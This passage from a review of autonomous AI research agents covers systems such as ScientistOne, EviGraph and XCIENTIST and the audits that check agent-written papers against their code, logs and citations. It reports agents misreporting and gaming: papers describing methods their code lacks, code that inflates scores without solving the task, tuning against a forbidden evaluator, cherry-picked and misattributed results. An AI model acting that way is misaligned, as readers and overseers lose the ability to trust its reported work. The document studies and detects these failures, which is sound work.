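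*Autonomous LLM-Driven Research* (2024), by Ifargan, Hafner and Kishony, presented data-to-paper, an early agent that links the numbers in its papers to the code behind them. The agent takes an existing dataset, chooses a hypothesis, writes the analysis code and produces a paper. A reader can click on a number in the text to trace it to its table, then to the output file behind the table, and then to the lines of code that created the file. If the agent converted the number, a note gives the formula.

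Ifargan and colleagues checked the papers by hand. Eight of the ten papers on two simple datasets had no major errors. The tables in every paper matched its analysis, but one paper misinterpreted a sound analysis and another used a faulty one. On a more complex dataset about infections among healthcare workers, the agent made major mistakes, such as merging two files incorrectly.

The agent also made errors in 90% of its papers when asked to repeat a published study that compared many prediction models. The rate fell to 10–20% when it had to compare fewer models. A few short comments from a person fixed such problems. The agent ran on OpenAI models from 2023 and earlier, so newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

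Ifargan and colleagues added the clickable links after most of these papers were written, so the error rates don't show whether the links help. A link would have led a suspicious reader to the code that merged the files incorrectly, but it would not have stopped the agent from making that mistake.

### How ScientistOne collects its evidence

ScientistOne, which Meng and Pfister call an experimental research prototype, starts collecting evidence with its first literature search. A person supplies two to four seed papers. The agent looks up the papers they cite and the papers that cite them, then repeats this once for the papers it found. This produces a citation graph of about 2,000 to 5,000 papers.

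A language model scores each paper for how relevant its method and problem are, and keeps about 500. If fewer than five are closely related, the run stops, because starting with so few could lead the research off topic. Over three rounds, other agents read about 100 of the papers in full and take structured notes. The agent then chooses a research direction and writes a brief with an experiment plan, the best known results and 25 to 40 references that can be traced to the notes.

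The search for a solution runs in five parallel branches, each starting from a different idea. In each branch, an agent writes a program and can submit up to four versions to the evaluator. The scaffold keeps the two best branches and replaces the other three with new ideas derived from them. After five rounds, it removes any solution flagged for a specification violation, picks the highest-scoring one left and runs ablations on it. The scores, logs and ablation results serve as evidence for the paper.

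### Evidence first, prose second

ScientistOne settles what it can claim before it writes the paper:

1. **Conceive.** A language model reads the collected material and drafts the argument of the paper as a structured outline. It attaches a tag to every factual claim, which points to a log line, score file, citation or ablation result.
2. **Ground.** An ordinary program checks the tags. The main score must match the best run, every file named in a tag must exist, and every baseline must come from the brief or carry the label "estimated". The program then calculates the share of claims that have support.
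3. **Critic.** A language model looks for problems that the program can't detect, such as contradictions, exaggerated claims, missing comparisons and unfair baselines.
4. **Resolve.** A language model rewrites the outline to fix these problems, and drops or softens unsupported claims. The agent repeats Ground, Critic and Resolve for up to two rounds. If too few claims have support, it abandons the run.
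5. **Compose.** Language models write the paper one section at a time from the checked outline. They tag each sentence that contains a number or a citation.

Some problems can remain after this loop, because it also ends when the number of flagged problems stops falling. Paraphrasing and rounding can also introduce new errors. A final component, the Claim Verifier, therefore checks the tagged draft again. A language model then rewrites the sentences that the Claim Verifier flagged and removes claims that still lack support.

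Meng and colleagues argue that agents produce more verifiable papers when they record evidence as they make each claim than when they look for it afterward. This seems plausible, and ScientistOne did best of the five agents in their 75-paper audit. But the agents differ in many other ways, and Meng and colleagues report no run of ScientistOne without the Claim Verifier, so the results don't show how much each part of the design contributes.

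The same problem affects Meng and colleagues' results with ScholarPeer, an automated reviewer that accepted six of ScientistOne's 15 papers, compared with two for the next-best agent. They credit the Claim Verifier with catching claims that contradict a paper's own data, such as "sub-millisecond latency" in a paper whose table lists 7.9 milliseconds.

### Which checks depend on a model's judgment?

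Some of ScientistOne's checks follow a fixed rule, while others rely on a language model:

| What the agent checks | Fixed rule | Language model's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Is it close enough to a value in the tagged evidence? | None |
| Citation | Is the work in the bibliography? | Does its abstract support the claim? |
| Method | Does the wording overlap with the tagged part of the log? | None |
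| Conclusion | None | Is it exaggerated, or does it contradict other claims? |

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, and persuasive writing doesn't affect it. But it can only test what its designers thought to specify. A language model can assess what a sentence means, although it may get the meaning wrong.

ScientistOne's citation check is weaker than its earlier literature search because the system reads papers in full during the search but gives the model that checks a citation only the abstract. Abstracts leave out most details, so the model may reject a correct claim about a paper's experiments or accept one that ignores a limitation described later in the paper.

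The standard requires a claim about methods to link to the code, but the Claim Verifier only checks the sentence for overlap with the experimental log. A sentence about a random search can therefore pass if the log mentions one, even if the agent later removed it. One of ScientistOne's 15 papers described a search guided by a language model, although the submitted program contained no such search. The overlap check may have missed this because language models did guide the search for the program itself, so the log could easily contain similar wording.

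Conclusions have no fixed check, and Meng and colleagues list this among the problems they haven't solved. Vague praise is also hard to check because it contains no number to compare with the log. They found exaggerations of this kind, such as "near-optimal", in ScientistOne's rejected papers.

### What a 5% tolerance lets through

Numerical claims are the easiest to check automatically. Meng and colleagues measured ScientistOne's claim provenance rate, the share of numerical claims whose value matches the log line named in the tag. The Claim Verifier extracted 639 numerical claims from the 15 papers, and 627 (98.1%) matched within 5%.

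Most of the 12 failures were mistakes by the extraction program. For example, it treated the memory size in "80GB GPU" as an experimental result and read part of a mathematical subscript as −1. Meng and colleagues found two to four real mismatches among the 12 failures, which would put the rate above 99%. They don't report a similar check of the 627 matches, so a wrong number could have passed there.

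A 5% tolerance is wide for this purpose. If the logged cost is 618.08, the paper could report anything from about 588 to 648. An agent whose program had a cost of 640, more than the human experts' 626.24, could report 618 and appear to beat them. ScientistOne's lead over the experts was below 5% on both Cloudcast and LLM-SQL, so on either task a paper could swap the two scores and both would still pass.

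ScientistOne's main scores are probably safe from this error. Ground separately compares them with the best run, and Meng and colleagues reproduced them exactly in all 12 papers where they could test this. The tolerance matters more for other numbers, such as ablation results, running times and baseline scores.

The right value can also be attached to the wrong quantity. The Claim Verifier accepts a match up to three lines above or below the tagged line, and it allows for differences in units, such as a fraction in the log and a percentage in the paper. Suppose a log contains these invented lines:

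- Line 40: new method, validation accuracy 0.842
- Line 41: new method, test accuracy 0.815
- Line 42: baseline, test accuracy 0.809

The paper reports a test accuracy of 0.842 for the new method, with a tag that points to line 41. The number is misattributed, because 0.842 is the validation accuracy and the test accuracy is 0.815. The error increases the method's lead over the baseline from 0.6 to 3.3 percentage points. The number still passes the check because it is within 5% of 0.815. It would pass even with no tolerance, because 0.842 appears on the line above the tagged one.

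*Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of misattributed numbers in agents' papers, uses the agents' complete working folders and extracts each number with its surrounding text, because a list of numbers is not enough to find such errors. It notes that some agents insert computed values into a paper through macros, short commands that stand for a value. This prevents typing errors, but an agent can still insert the wrong value.

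Ren and colleagues use a stricter rule to evaluate papers. A number matches only if the record gives the same value for the same metric, method, dataset and experimental setting. The rule allows exact unit conversions and normal rounding, so 618.1 would match 618.08 but 619 would not. The invented accuracy of 0.842 would fail this test. However, a language model has to decide whether the paper and the record describe the same quantity, so the check is no longer fully mechanical.

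### Readers don't get the tags

After the final check, ScientistOne removes all the evidence tags from the paper, so a reader of the finished text can't see which log line the agent used for a number, or which claims the Claim Verifier tested and how.

Meng and colleagues have released 21 of the papers with their solver code on the project's website. With the code and the evaluator, a reader can re-run a solution and check its main score. This doesn't help much with a number from an ablation or a statement about earlier work, because the reader would have to find the evidence again. Readers who can't find it have to trust that the developers' check worked.

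Other systems show that the links can stay. Data-to-paper keeps them in the finished document. *Data Journalist Agent* (2026) describes a system that turns data into news stories and links each part of the published page to a line of code or a web address. The agents on alphaXiv kept a public ledger of the files behind 1.92 million reported numbers. ScientistOne could publish the tagged draft and the log next to the clean paper.

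### EviGraph: repairing everything that depends on an error

ScientistOne attaches its tags once the experiments are over. EviGraph, the agent Ren and colleagues built, maintains a graph of the whole argument and uses it to decide what to do next. The graph has six kinds of node, connected like this:

Problem → Gap → Hypothesis → Experiment → Finding → Claim

A problem identifies a gap in earlier work, and the gap motivates a hypothesis. An experiment tests the hypothesis and produces a finding, which supports a claim. The graph can branch, so several experiments can test one hypothesis and several findings can support one claim.

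Each connection has its own test. An experiment must be able to distinguish the predicted outcome from one that would refute the hypothesis. A finding must agree with the records of a valid run, and a claim must be fully supported by its findings. A negative result is acceptable as long as the claim reflects it.

A language model searches the graph for the earliest weak node. The agent then repairs that node and rebuilds everything that depends on it. It saves a copy of the graph at each step and rejects any repair that increases the number of weak nodes or breaks a valid chain. It starts writing the paper only when every claim to be included has a valid chain. If it runs out of budget first, it reports the work as incomplete.

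Ren and colleagues describe a run on classifying short texts. The research gap was that existing classifiers were too complicated, but the agent's hypothesis was about attention patterns inside a language model. The experiment ran successfully, so an agent that only checked whether each stage had finished would have continued. EviGraph detected that the hypothesis did not address the gap, and regenerated the hypothesis, experiment, finding and claim in that order.

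They compared EviGraph with AutoResearchClaw and NanoResearch, an agent that improves over several rounds of feedback from a simulated scientist. All three used the same language model on 45 research tasks. Language models extracted the claims and numbers from the finished papers, then judged them against the records without knowing which agent had written the paper:

| Agent | Claims supported by the run's evidence | Reported values that match the records |
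|---|---|---|
| EviGraph | 37.85% | 87.73% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 27% | 53% |
| NanoResearch | 14.4% | 96.15% |

NanoResearch had the most accurate numbers but the least support for its claims. An agent can evidently copy numbers correctly and still make claims that its experiments don't support.

EviGraph's support rate looks low for an agent that requires a valid chain for every claim. This is partly because the test counts broad and implicit statements and statements about earlier work as claims, while the judge may use only evidence from the run itself. Ren and colleagues therefore consider the figure conservative.

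This explanation doesn't cover the numbers. About one in eight didn't match the records, though some may have failed only because the records were ambiguous, which counts as a mismatch under the strict rule. The rate can't be compared with ScientistOne's 98.1%, which comes from a much looser rule.

The graph also cannot link a claim to a finding that counts against it, so the agent has to mention conflicting evidence in the claim's wording, where a reader may find it harder to notice. Rasheed and colleagues want agents to record such conflicts explicitly.

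### XCIENTIST: keeping the method and the claim in step

A research plan often changes during the work, and the paper may still describe the old version. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the term "claim drift" for the resulting mismatch between a claim that the agent presents as supported and the sources, code or experiments behind it. Changing the plan is not drift if the agent updates the paper's description and conclusions to match.

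Their agent, XCIENTIST, tries to prevent drift in two main ways. The first is a database of methods, baselines, datasets and results from about 50,000 computer science papers. It stores passages word for word, so the agent can return to the original wording when it plans an experiment.

The second is a set of validation contracts. Before each stage, the agent writes down what the stage may change, what files it must produce and what counts as finished. One component does the work and another checks the files against the contract. The contract also requires a separate ablation for each part of the new method, so a missing ablation is easy to notice.

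A traffic-forecasting project shows why this matters. The plan was to add a correction to an existing model called Graph WaveNet, but the first version replaced the model and performed worse. Later versions restored Graph WaveNet. An ablation showed that one new component made almost no difference, and the agent replaced it. The final version reduced the average error from 1.588 to 1.556.

Wang and colleagues audited XCIENTIST and three other agents on three research tasks. For each claim, they asked up to three questions: does it represent its sources correctly, did the agent run the method it describes, and do the experiments support the conclusion? An LLM judge classified each answer as supported, drifted or unverifiable. Their main measure, the audit claim drift rate, adds the last two together:

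(drifted + unverifiable) / all claims that the question applies to

XCIENTIST had the lowest rate in all nine combinations of task and question. Its rates ranged from 3.6% to 16.7%, while the other agents' ranged from 10% to 100%.

But most of the difference came from claims that the judge couldn't verify. GPT-6 Astra later searched more widely for evidence on these claims. The table adds up the results for all three tasks, and a claim can count more than once if several questions apply to it:

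| Agent | Claims checked | Drifted, first audit | Unverifiable, first audit | Drifted, after wider search | Unverifiable, after wider search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 | 26 | 4 | 3 |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 | 9 | 9 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 | 16 | 9 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 | 51 | 23 | 7 |

In the first audit, XCIENTIST and EvoScientist both had confirmed drift rates just under 1%. After the wider search, EvoScientist's rate rose to about 8% and XCIENTIST's only to about 1%. Incomplete records had hidden most of EvoScientist's mismatches. But the search also found support for 39 of the 56 EvoScientist claims that had been unverifiable, so a claim without an accessible record is often correct.

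The comparison may favor XCIENTIST. Its developers designed the audit, and the three questions match the connections their agent was built to record. The judge also assessed each agent on its own claims, which differed in number and difficulty. When people reviewed 20 of the judge's decisions, they kept 14 and changed six to "supported", in most cases because they found records the judge didn't have.

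## How well can a finished paper be checked against its code and logs?

An auditor can check a paper's main score fairly reliably by rerunning its code. It is harder to check whether the code uses the method the paper describes, or whether the paper's other numbers come from the right experiments. Current tools find many such errors but miss many others, so a paper that passes may still be wrong. Some tools also fail to confirm many correct numbers.

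### Google's audit of 75 papers

Meng and colleagues designed an audit that works on any agent's finished paper, even if the agent kept no evidence tags. They applied it to their 75 papers, 15 from each agent. One of the audit's four checks looks up the references. The other three use the code:

- Score verification: a language model extracts the main score from the paper. The auditors run the submitted program through the task's evaluator five times and compare the average with the paper's score.
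- Specification violation: five LLM judges look for code that earns its score by breaking the task's rules. A paper counts as a violation if at least three of them flag it.
- Method-code alignment: LLM judges compare the paper's account of the method with the program, and the majority decides.

People reviewed every failure that the first two checks flagged and removed a few false alarms. They reviewed only a sample of the method-code verdicts.

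The auditors run the evaluator five times because some scores vary by chance. A paper's score passes if it differs from the average by no more than

max(1%, 3σ / |s̄|)

where s̄ is the average of the five runs and σ is their standard deviation. If a program averages 3,200 with a standard deviation of 30, the tolerance is 90/3,200, or about 2.8%. If it scores 618.08 every time, the tolerance is 1%, so the paper could report anything from about 612 to 624. This is much stricter than the 5% that ScientistOne's own Claim Verifier allows.

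| Agent | Main score reproduced | Specification violations | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

The score check covers only 12 papers per agent because it leaves out EPLB, where the score depends on the speed of the hardware. DeepScientist was one paper behind ScientistOne on scores, and AI-Researcher was two papers behind it on methods. Either gap could be due to chance, but only ScientistOne did well on both.

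### Scores that did not reproduce

An AutoResearchClaw paper on LLM-SQL, a task scored from 0 to 1, introduced a routine called SCOR and reported a score of 1,538,006.69. The agent had computed an internal measure of how much text a language model could reuse and presented it as the benchmark score. The paper was internally consistent because it defined its own evaluation procedure and compared SCOR with a baseline that scored 1,537,927.99. Even on this scale, the improvement was only 0.005%. The submitted program crashed when the auditors ran it.

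The auditors confirmed 22 score errors, including some in EPLB papers but none in ScientistOne's. In 13 cases, the paper and the code measured the same thing but gave different values. Nine of these gaps were smaller than 5%, and all nine made the paper's result look better. If small errors were equally likely to help or hurt, all nine would favor the paper only about one time in 500. One likely explanation is that the agents ran a noisy evaluator more than once and reported the best result.

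Another four errors came from AI Scientist-v2, whose writing model is given results from every stage of the search. In one Prism paper, the chosen program scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, which came from an ablation. Meng and colleagues call these errors cherry-picking, though one of the four papers reported a score worse than its program's actual score. The auditors could trace the 25.39 because the ablation results were still in the run's files. Luo and colleagues similarly note that comparing a paper with the full record of experiments can show when results were chosen after the fact.

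A score that does not reproduce isn't always false. Some of AutoResearchClaw's programs crashed only because helper files were missing. Another of its papers understated its result, reporting 12.74 on Prism when its program scores 26.24. The programs behind two AI Scientist-v2 papers had tuned their own settings during the search, but a software switch turned the tuning off when the auditors ran them. One of these programs scored 26.26 with tuning and 22.34 without.

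### A working program with an invented description

An AutoResearchClaw paper on TXN, the task of ordering database transactions, shows why it isn't enough to reproduce the score. The paper reported 3,311, and the auditors' runs averaged 3,214. The gap of about 3% was just outside the tolerance, so the score was nearly right. But the paper credited it to an algorithm called STAR, and the program worked quite differently:

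| What the paper describes | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Detects conflicts between transactions with compact binary codes | Uses ordinary Python sets |
| Replaces the full cost simulation with a quick estimate | Runs the full simulation at every step |
| Spreads the most contested transactions evenly through the schedule | Groups together the data that transactions read most |

Meng and colleagues trace this to the agent's design. AutoResearchClaw writes code in stages 10 to 13 and the paper in stages 16 to 23, and the component that writes the paper has no access to the program's logic. It works from data about the experiment and invents names and descriptions that fit the data.

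The judges recorded 95 mismatches in 25 papers, not counting AI Scientist-v2. In 49 of them, a part of the method was missing from the code or did much less than the paper described. In 37, the program used a different kind of algorithm. One paper described 36 strategies for prompting a language model, but its program only reordered the table by fixed rules.

Meng and colleagues classify the remaining nine, all from AutoResearchClaw, as deceptive. In four of these, a hidden setting switches between several programs, but the paper describes only one of them. Calling these four deceptive may be too harsh, because the settings have names like "CONDITION" and "ABLATION", which suggest that the agent used them to run its experiments. In the other five, the code inflates the score without solving the task.

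Simpler checks can miss mismatches like these. XCIENTIST, the agent with validation contracts, checks that every function named in its report exists in the code and that the settings match. In one project, this check found no substantive mismatch. But a function can exist and still do something other than what the report describes, and Wang and colleagues say the check does not replace an audit of individual claims.

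### How fair was the comparison?

Meng and colleagues built the winning agent themselves and designed it around the standard that the audit measures. They also adapted the other four agents to the tasks. DeepScientist needed only new prompts and AutoResearchClaw two small patches, but they changed or added 16 files for AI Scientist-v2 and changed 19 for AI-Researcher. They tried to be generous, for example by giving AutoResearchClaw 20 rounds of refinement instead of its usual three, but they acknowledge that the original developers might have gotten better results.

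The adaptation seriously distorted AI Scientist-v2's results on specification violations and method-code alignment. The auditors tested the highest-scoring program from each run, but the agent had written its papers about the program its own language model preferred. The two programs differed in all 15 runs, and the team did not have the papers rewritten. The starting code also included the task's evaluator, and in ten runs the agent copied this pattern to tune its program against the evaluator, which the rules forbid. The project's website therefore advises readers to leave AI Scientist-v2 out of comparisons on both measures. Meng and colleagues consider its score check valid, though the mismatch between the papers and the tested programs could plausibly affect that too.

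The researchers did not measure how many failures went undetected, but they expect the true rates to be higher than the audit found. Requiring a majority vote caused at least one miss, when only two of the five judges flagged a program that exploited a gap in an evaluator.

Google's own accounts of the audit also differ. An abstract on its publications site, *Scientist One: Verifiable Autonomous Research via Chain of Evidence*, describes an audit of 60 papers from four systems. The method matched the code in only 7 of ScientistOne's 15 papers (47%) and in at most 2 of 15 for any other agent. The papers, judges or criteria may have changed between versions, but the abstract doesn't explain the difference. The ranking is better supported than the rates, because ScientistOne comes first in both versions but its rate in the other is 93%.

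A second discrepancy concerns ScientistOne's only misaligned paper, which described a nonexistent search guided by a language model. According to the preprint's main text, this paper called its program a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver". In their blog post, Meng and Pfister use the same phrase as an example of the competing systems' errors. The preprint's appendix may explain this, because it lists a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" under AI-Researcher for the same task, Cloudcast. Both agents used the same language model, so both may have come up with the phrase, or one of the attributions may be a mistake. Either way, readers of the blog post alone would not learn that ScientistOne had made this kind of error.

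### Clear papers, weak research

Meng and colleagues also had ScholarPeer, the automated reviewer, rate all 75 papers from 1 to 4. The agents' average scores ranged from 2.5 to 3.1 for clarity, but only from 1.1 to 2.3 for soundness. ScientistOne had the highest soundness score and an ordinary clarity score of 3.0. ScholarPeer's most common criticisms were that papers did not compare their method with published ones, or tested it only on a stand-in measure instead of a complete system.

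A paper could have a reproducible score and still get a low soundness rating from the reviewer. DeepScientist's main scores were reproduced in 11 of 12 papers, but its papers averaged 1.7 for soundness. The ratings may be unreliable for individual papers, since ScientistOne's three papers on EPLB got overall ratings of 1, 3 and 8 out of 10. However, Meng and colleagues attribute the low ratings to exaggerated claims that the Claim Verifier missed.

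### How many mismatches do LLM judges miss?

Tests on papers with known errors give some idea of what the method-code check could have missed. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected 92 real mismatches between published papers and their code. Users had reported some on GitHub, and researchers trying to reproduce the papers had found the others. In one case, the paper did not mention that the code forced two values into the range from 0 to 1.

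In one study, 22 language models were given papers with their code and asked to list the mismatches. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 46.7% of the known ones. Models were best at noticing steps that the paper describes but the code lacks, and worst at noticing important steps in the code that the paper leaves out. Those omissions are probably harder to spot because code is full of details that no paper needs to mention, and the model has to work out which ones matter.

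Most of the mismatches the models reported were real. For 20 papers, Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked the reported mismatches that were not on their list and found that 94% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 86% of GPT-5's were correct. They argue that missed mismatches are the bigger problem, because a person can look into a false alarm but has no reason to look into a mismatch nobody reported.

Meng and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two best models in this test, to judge method-code alignment. Their judges probably missed less than half of the mismatches, because the ADRS programs are short and models do worse on long inputs. The judges also only had to give one verdict per paper, which can be right even if they miss some mismatches.

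Better procedures improve these checks. In *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one agent lists the paper's claims and another looks for each of them in the code. Then one agent lists the important steps in the code and another looks for them in the paper. The agents discuss vague descriptions so that they don't report a mismatch when the code is one reasonable reading of the text. They also filter out trivial details.

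Of the same 92 mismatches, a single GPT-5.4 agent found 59% and Dude found 80%. About 94% of Dude's reports were correct. Two-way searching without the discussion and filtering found 75% of the mismatches, but only 74% of its reports were correct. Liu and colleagues also ran Dude on 20 recent papers from leading AI conferences, and it reported 45 real mismatches and three false ones. Published papers can evidently contain mismatches too, so requiring a perfect match would set a higher standard than many of them meet.

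### Tracing individual numbers

The audit by Meng and colleagues re-checks one score per paper, but a paper can contain hundreds of numbers. *Beyond fabrication*, by Mosab Alfaqeeh and colleagues, presents a program that tries to trace each one. The program uses no language model, so it always gives the same answer for the same input, and a person can see how it reached it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested it on papers from Into the Unknown, the benchmark of follow-up studies.

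The checker extracts numbers that have a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent and at least two significant digits. It also extracts the words around each number, or the row label, column header and caption if the number is in a table. It then searches the run's result files and logs. It ignores code and the agent's own notes, because a number there doesn't show that an experiment produced it. Each number has to pass three tests:

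1. Value match. Some value in the files must round to the number in the paper. If the paper gives *v* with *d* decimal places, a value *u* matches when |*u* − *v*| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ. For percentages the checker also tries 100*u*, so 8.04% matches 0.0804.
2. Context score. Let *C* be the set of words around the number in the paper and *E* the set of words that label the value in the file. The score is |*C* ∩ *E*| / √(|*C* ∪ *E*| × |*C*|), and the best-scoring match must reach at least 0.12.
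3. Decoy test. The checker repeats the first two steps with ten wrong values close to the real one: *v* + *k* × 10⁻ᵈ, where *k* is ±2, ±4, ±6, ±8 or ±10. It then calculates *p* = (1 + the number of decoys that score at least as high as *v*) / 11, which must be no more than 0.1.

The context score measures how many words the text around a number in the paper shares with the label in the file. If the text has nine relevant words, the label has five, and they share four, there are ten different words between them and the score is 4/√(10 × 9), or about 0.42. If they share only one, there are 13 different words and the score is about 0.09, which is too low.

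The decoy test guards against coincidental matches. In a file with hundreds of similar results under similar labels, a wrong value could easily match some entry as well as a correct one would. If no decoy does as well as the real value, *p* is 1/11, or about 0.09, and the number passes. If even one does, *p* is 2/11, or about 0.18, and the number fails.

The checker labels a number "certified" if it passes all three tests, "unattributed" if its value is in the files but it fails a later test, and "untraced" if the value is missing. It also treats a value as missing if it occurs only in bulk data, such as a list of thousands of raw measurements.

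In the test, one paper reported that a quantity called half-chain entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. Two values in the files matched, and the better match was 0.87487, labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits". That match had a context score of 0.38 and no decoy scored as high, so the checker certified the reported number.

Another paper gave 0.1000 as the result of a method for encoding sensor data. This value occurred 24 times in the agent's files, so a simple search would have accepted it. But the best match was a configuration setting with a context score of 0.11, so the checker left the number unattributed. The people who labeled the data reached the same conclusions about both numbers independently.

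### Are the unsupported numbers misattributed or invented?

To test the checker, members of the research team labeled 256 numbers from 18 of the benchmark's submissions without seeing the checker's verdicts. They labeled each number as traceable, wrong source, not found, or not a claim (used for settings and extraction errors). Two people labeled 48 of the numbers separately and agreed on 94% of them, after one of them corrected four labels that broke the written rules.

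Excluding 45 numbers that were not claims, 158 of the remaining 211 were traceable and 53 were not. For 47 of those 53, the value existed in the agent's files but belonged to something else. The sample contained more certified numbers than a typical paper. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are misattributed.

Some papers reported a standard deviation as an average, or one run's result as the average of several runs. One reported the baseline's fidelity of 0.9992 as the new method's. These errors suggest careless record-keeping, and developers could prevent many of them by having agents insert results from clearly labeled files.

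Still, the estimate of 81% may be too high. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also searched the files for values they had deliberately made wrong, and 88% of these turned up somewhere, or 72% when bulk data was excluded. A match doesn't show where the agent got a number, so an invented number could easily match something by chance and be counted as misattributed. This seems to have happened at least occasionally. One paper reported a multiplier of 1.57, and the only match was a log line about a step that took 1.57 seconds.

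The agent did not necessarily invent the six numbers that people could not find. It may have calculated a value without saving it, or copied it from an earlier publication.

### Why "not verified" does not mean false

The checker certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and 78 of those 85 (92%) were traceable. It did about as well on submissions that the team had set aside until the checker's rules were final, with 27 of 29 correct. However, it certifies only an estimated 23% of the numbers in a paper.

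People judged that 80 of the 126 numbers the checker left uncertified were traceable, so a reader who treated every uncertified number as false would be wrong about 63% of them. Sometimes the right source scored just below the threshold because the sentence contained several numbers and too many other words. In other cases, a log line or a vaguely labeled value got a higher score than the real source.

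Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared the checker with two alternatives. One accepts any number whose value occurs in the files. The other is an LLM verifier, Claude Opus 5.5, which was given the same passage and the same three best matches as the human labelers.

| Method | Traceable numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the value alone | 158 of 158 | 50 of 53 |
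| Checker | 78 of 158 | 7 of 53 |
| LLM verifier | about 95% | 19 of 53 |

Searching the files for a value alone is almost useless for finding misattributed numbers, because those numbers are in the files by definition. In one sample, 87% of unsupported numbers passed this check, and in the other, 95% did.

The LLM verifier recognized nearly all the traceable numbers, but it also wrongly accepted 19 numbers, all of them misattributed. It was much better at detecting that a number had no source than that it had the wrong one. The verifier and the checker work well together. In the data not used for tuning, they both accepted the same 52 numbers, 51 of which were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the checker certify what it can, then using a language model to sort the rest for human review.

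Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the checker on 99 of the benchmark's 135 submissions; most of the others had files that were too large. It certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8–17% for the other seven agents. The checker recognizes traceable numbers equally well for Sol and for the other agents combined, so the researchers conclude that the two OpenAI agents' numbers are more traceable.

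That can't be the whole explanation. If about 92% of certified numbers are correct, the checker must have recognized at least 70% of Astra's traceable numbers, compared with about a third across the benchmark. Astra's files probably have clearer labels, which makes its numbers easier to trace but doesn't make them more accurate. The test also included only four Astra papers.

Claude Opus 5.5 passed about 93% of the integrity items in the papers the checker could process, but the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. The benchmark's judge has only two or three items about traceable numbers per paper, so it may mainly check headline results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that the headline results are correct and that many of the smaller numbers are harder to trace, but they have not confirmed this.

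### A second judge passes twice as many papers

The benchmark's official judge, GPT-6 Astra, rated its own papers highest, raising the possibility of bias. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and grading lists. GPT-6 Astra had passed six of the 30 on integrity. Claude Opus 5.5 passed five of those six and seven others, for a total of 12.

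The table shows the average share of integrity items that each judge failed:

| Papers by agents from | GPT-6 Astra as judge | Claude Opus 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of open-weight models | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Both judges rated the OpenAI agents' papers best, so the official judge's bias toward OpenAI, its own developer, is unlikely to explain their whole lead. The second judge was especially lenient toward agents from Anthropic, its own developer, but with 30 papers this could be chance. The two judging setups also used different software, so the difference in models may not explain all of the disagreement.

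Each judge was very consistent when it graded the same paper again, so regrading with the same judge doesn't show how much a pass rate depends on the choice of judge. Nobody has checked which judge was right when they disagreed.

### ReAgent runs the whole repository

Programs for the ADRS tasks are easy to re-run because each task comes with an evaluator. Most research code doesn't. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, built ReAgent, an auditing agent that has to work out how to run an unfamiliar repository, the folder with a project's code and data. It works in two phases:

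1. It lists the paper's claims, with the dataset, settings and reported result for each. It then finds the code that belongs to each claim and looks for mismatches without running anything.
2. It plans an experiment for each claim that needs one, sets up the software and data, runs the code and saves the output as evidence. It may repair a file path or a similar detail, but it must not change the method.

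ReAgent gives each result it tests one of four labels: matched, mismatched, blocked or not reproduced. "Blocked" means something needed for the test was missing or broken. One paper reported an image-quality score of 32.24, but ReAgent got only 30.66. The file that should have contained the trained model was a web page, so ReAgent could not run the full process. It labeled the result blocked, since the lower score did not show that the paper was wrong.

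Shen and colleagues tested ReAgent on repositories published by AutoSOTA, an agent that tries to improve on the best existing AI models. Of the 188 repositories, 92 could not be audited, 79 of them because data or trained models were unavailable. People checked the other 96 by hand, with AI help, to establish the right answers.

In 28 of the 96 repositories, the code did not match the report. The most common mismatches were methods that differed substantially from their description (10) and leaks of test data or answers into training (7). Only one repository had results typed directly into the code. The reported results were reproducible in 33 repositories, but eight of these also had a mismatch. A check that only reran the code would have passed all eight. ReAgent's first phase, which reads the code without running it, caught seven of them.

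ReAgent was right about both the code and the results in 71% of the repositories, compared with 35% for Codex using the same model, GPT-5.4. In one case, Codex took a shortcut to save computing time and wrongly concluded that an improvement could not be verified, while ReAgent ran the full evaluation and got exactly the reported value.

ReAgent was more convincing at running code than at reading it. It was right 91% of the time about whether a result was reproducible and 78% of the time about whether a repository had a mismatch. But approving every repository would have scored 71% on mismatches, because most had none. The published rates imply that ReAgent found 23 of the 28 flawed repositories and raised false alarms about 16 of the 68 sound ones. An auditing method adapted from the work of Luo and colleagues found all 28, but it flagged 94 of the 96 repositories.

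## Do the cited sources exist and say what the paper claims?

The works that agents cite usually exist, especially if the agent copies its references from a database, but it is much less certain that they support the paper's claims. In a 2026 test of leading language models, the cited pages supported only 39–77% of the claims that cited them.

A citation can fail in three ways. The cited work may not exist, the entry may get its details wrong, or the work may not support the sentence that cites it. Each failure needs its own check:

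- Existence: a program looks up the title or identifier in scholarly databases. The most common identifier is the DOI, a permanent code for a publication.
- Details: a program compares the title, authors, year and journal with the database record.
- Support: a person or a language model reads the cited work and judges whether a passage in it backs up the sentence.

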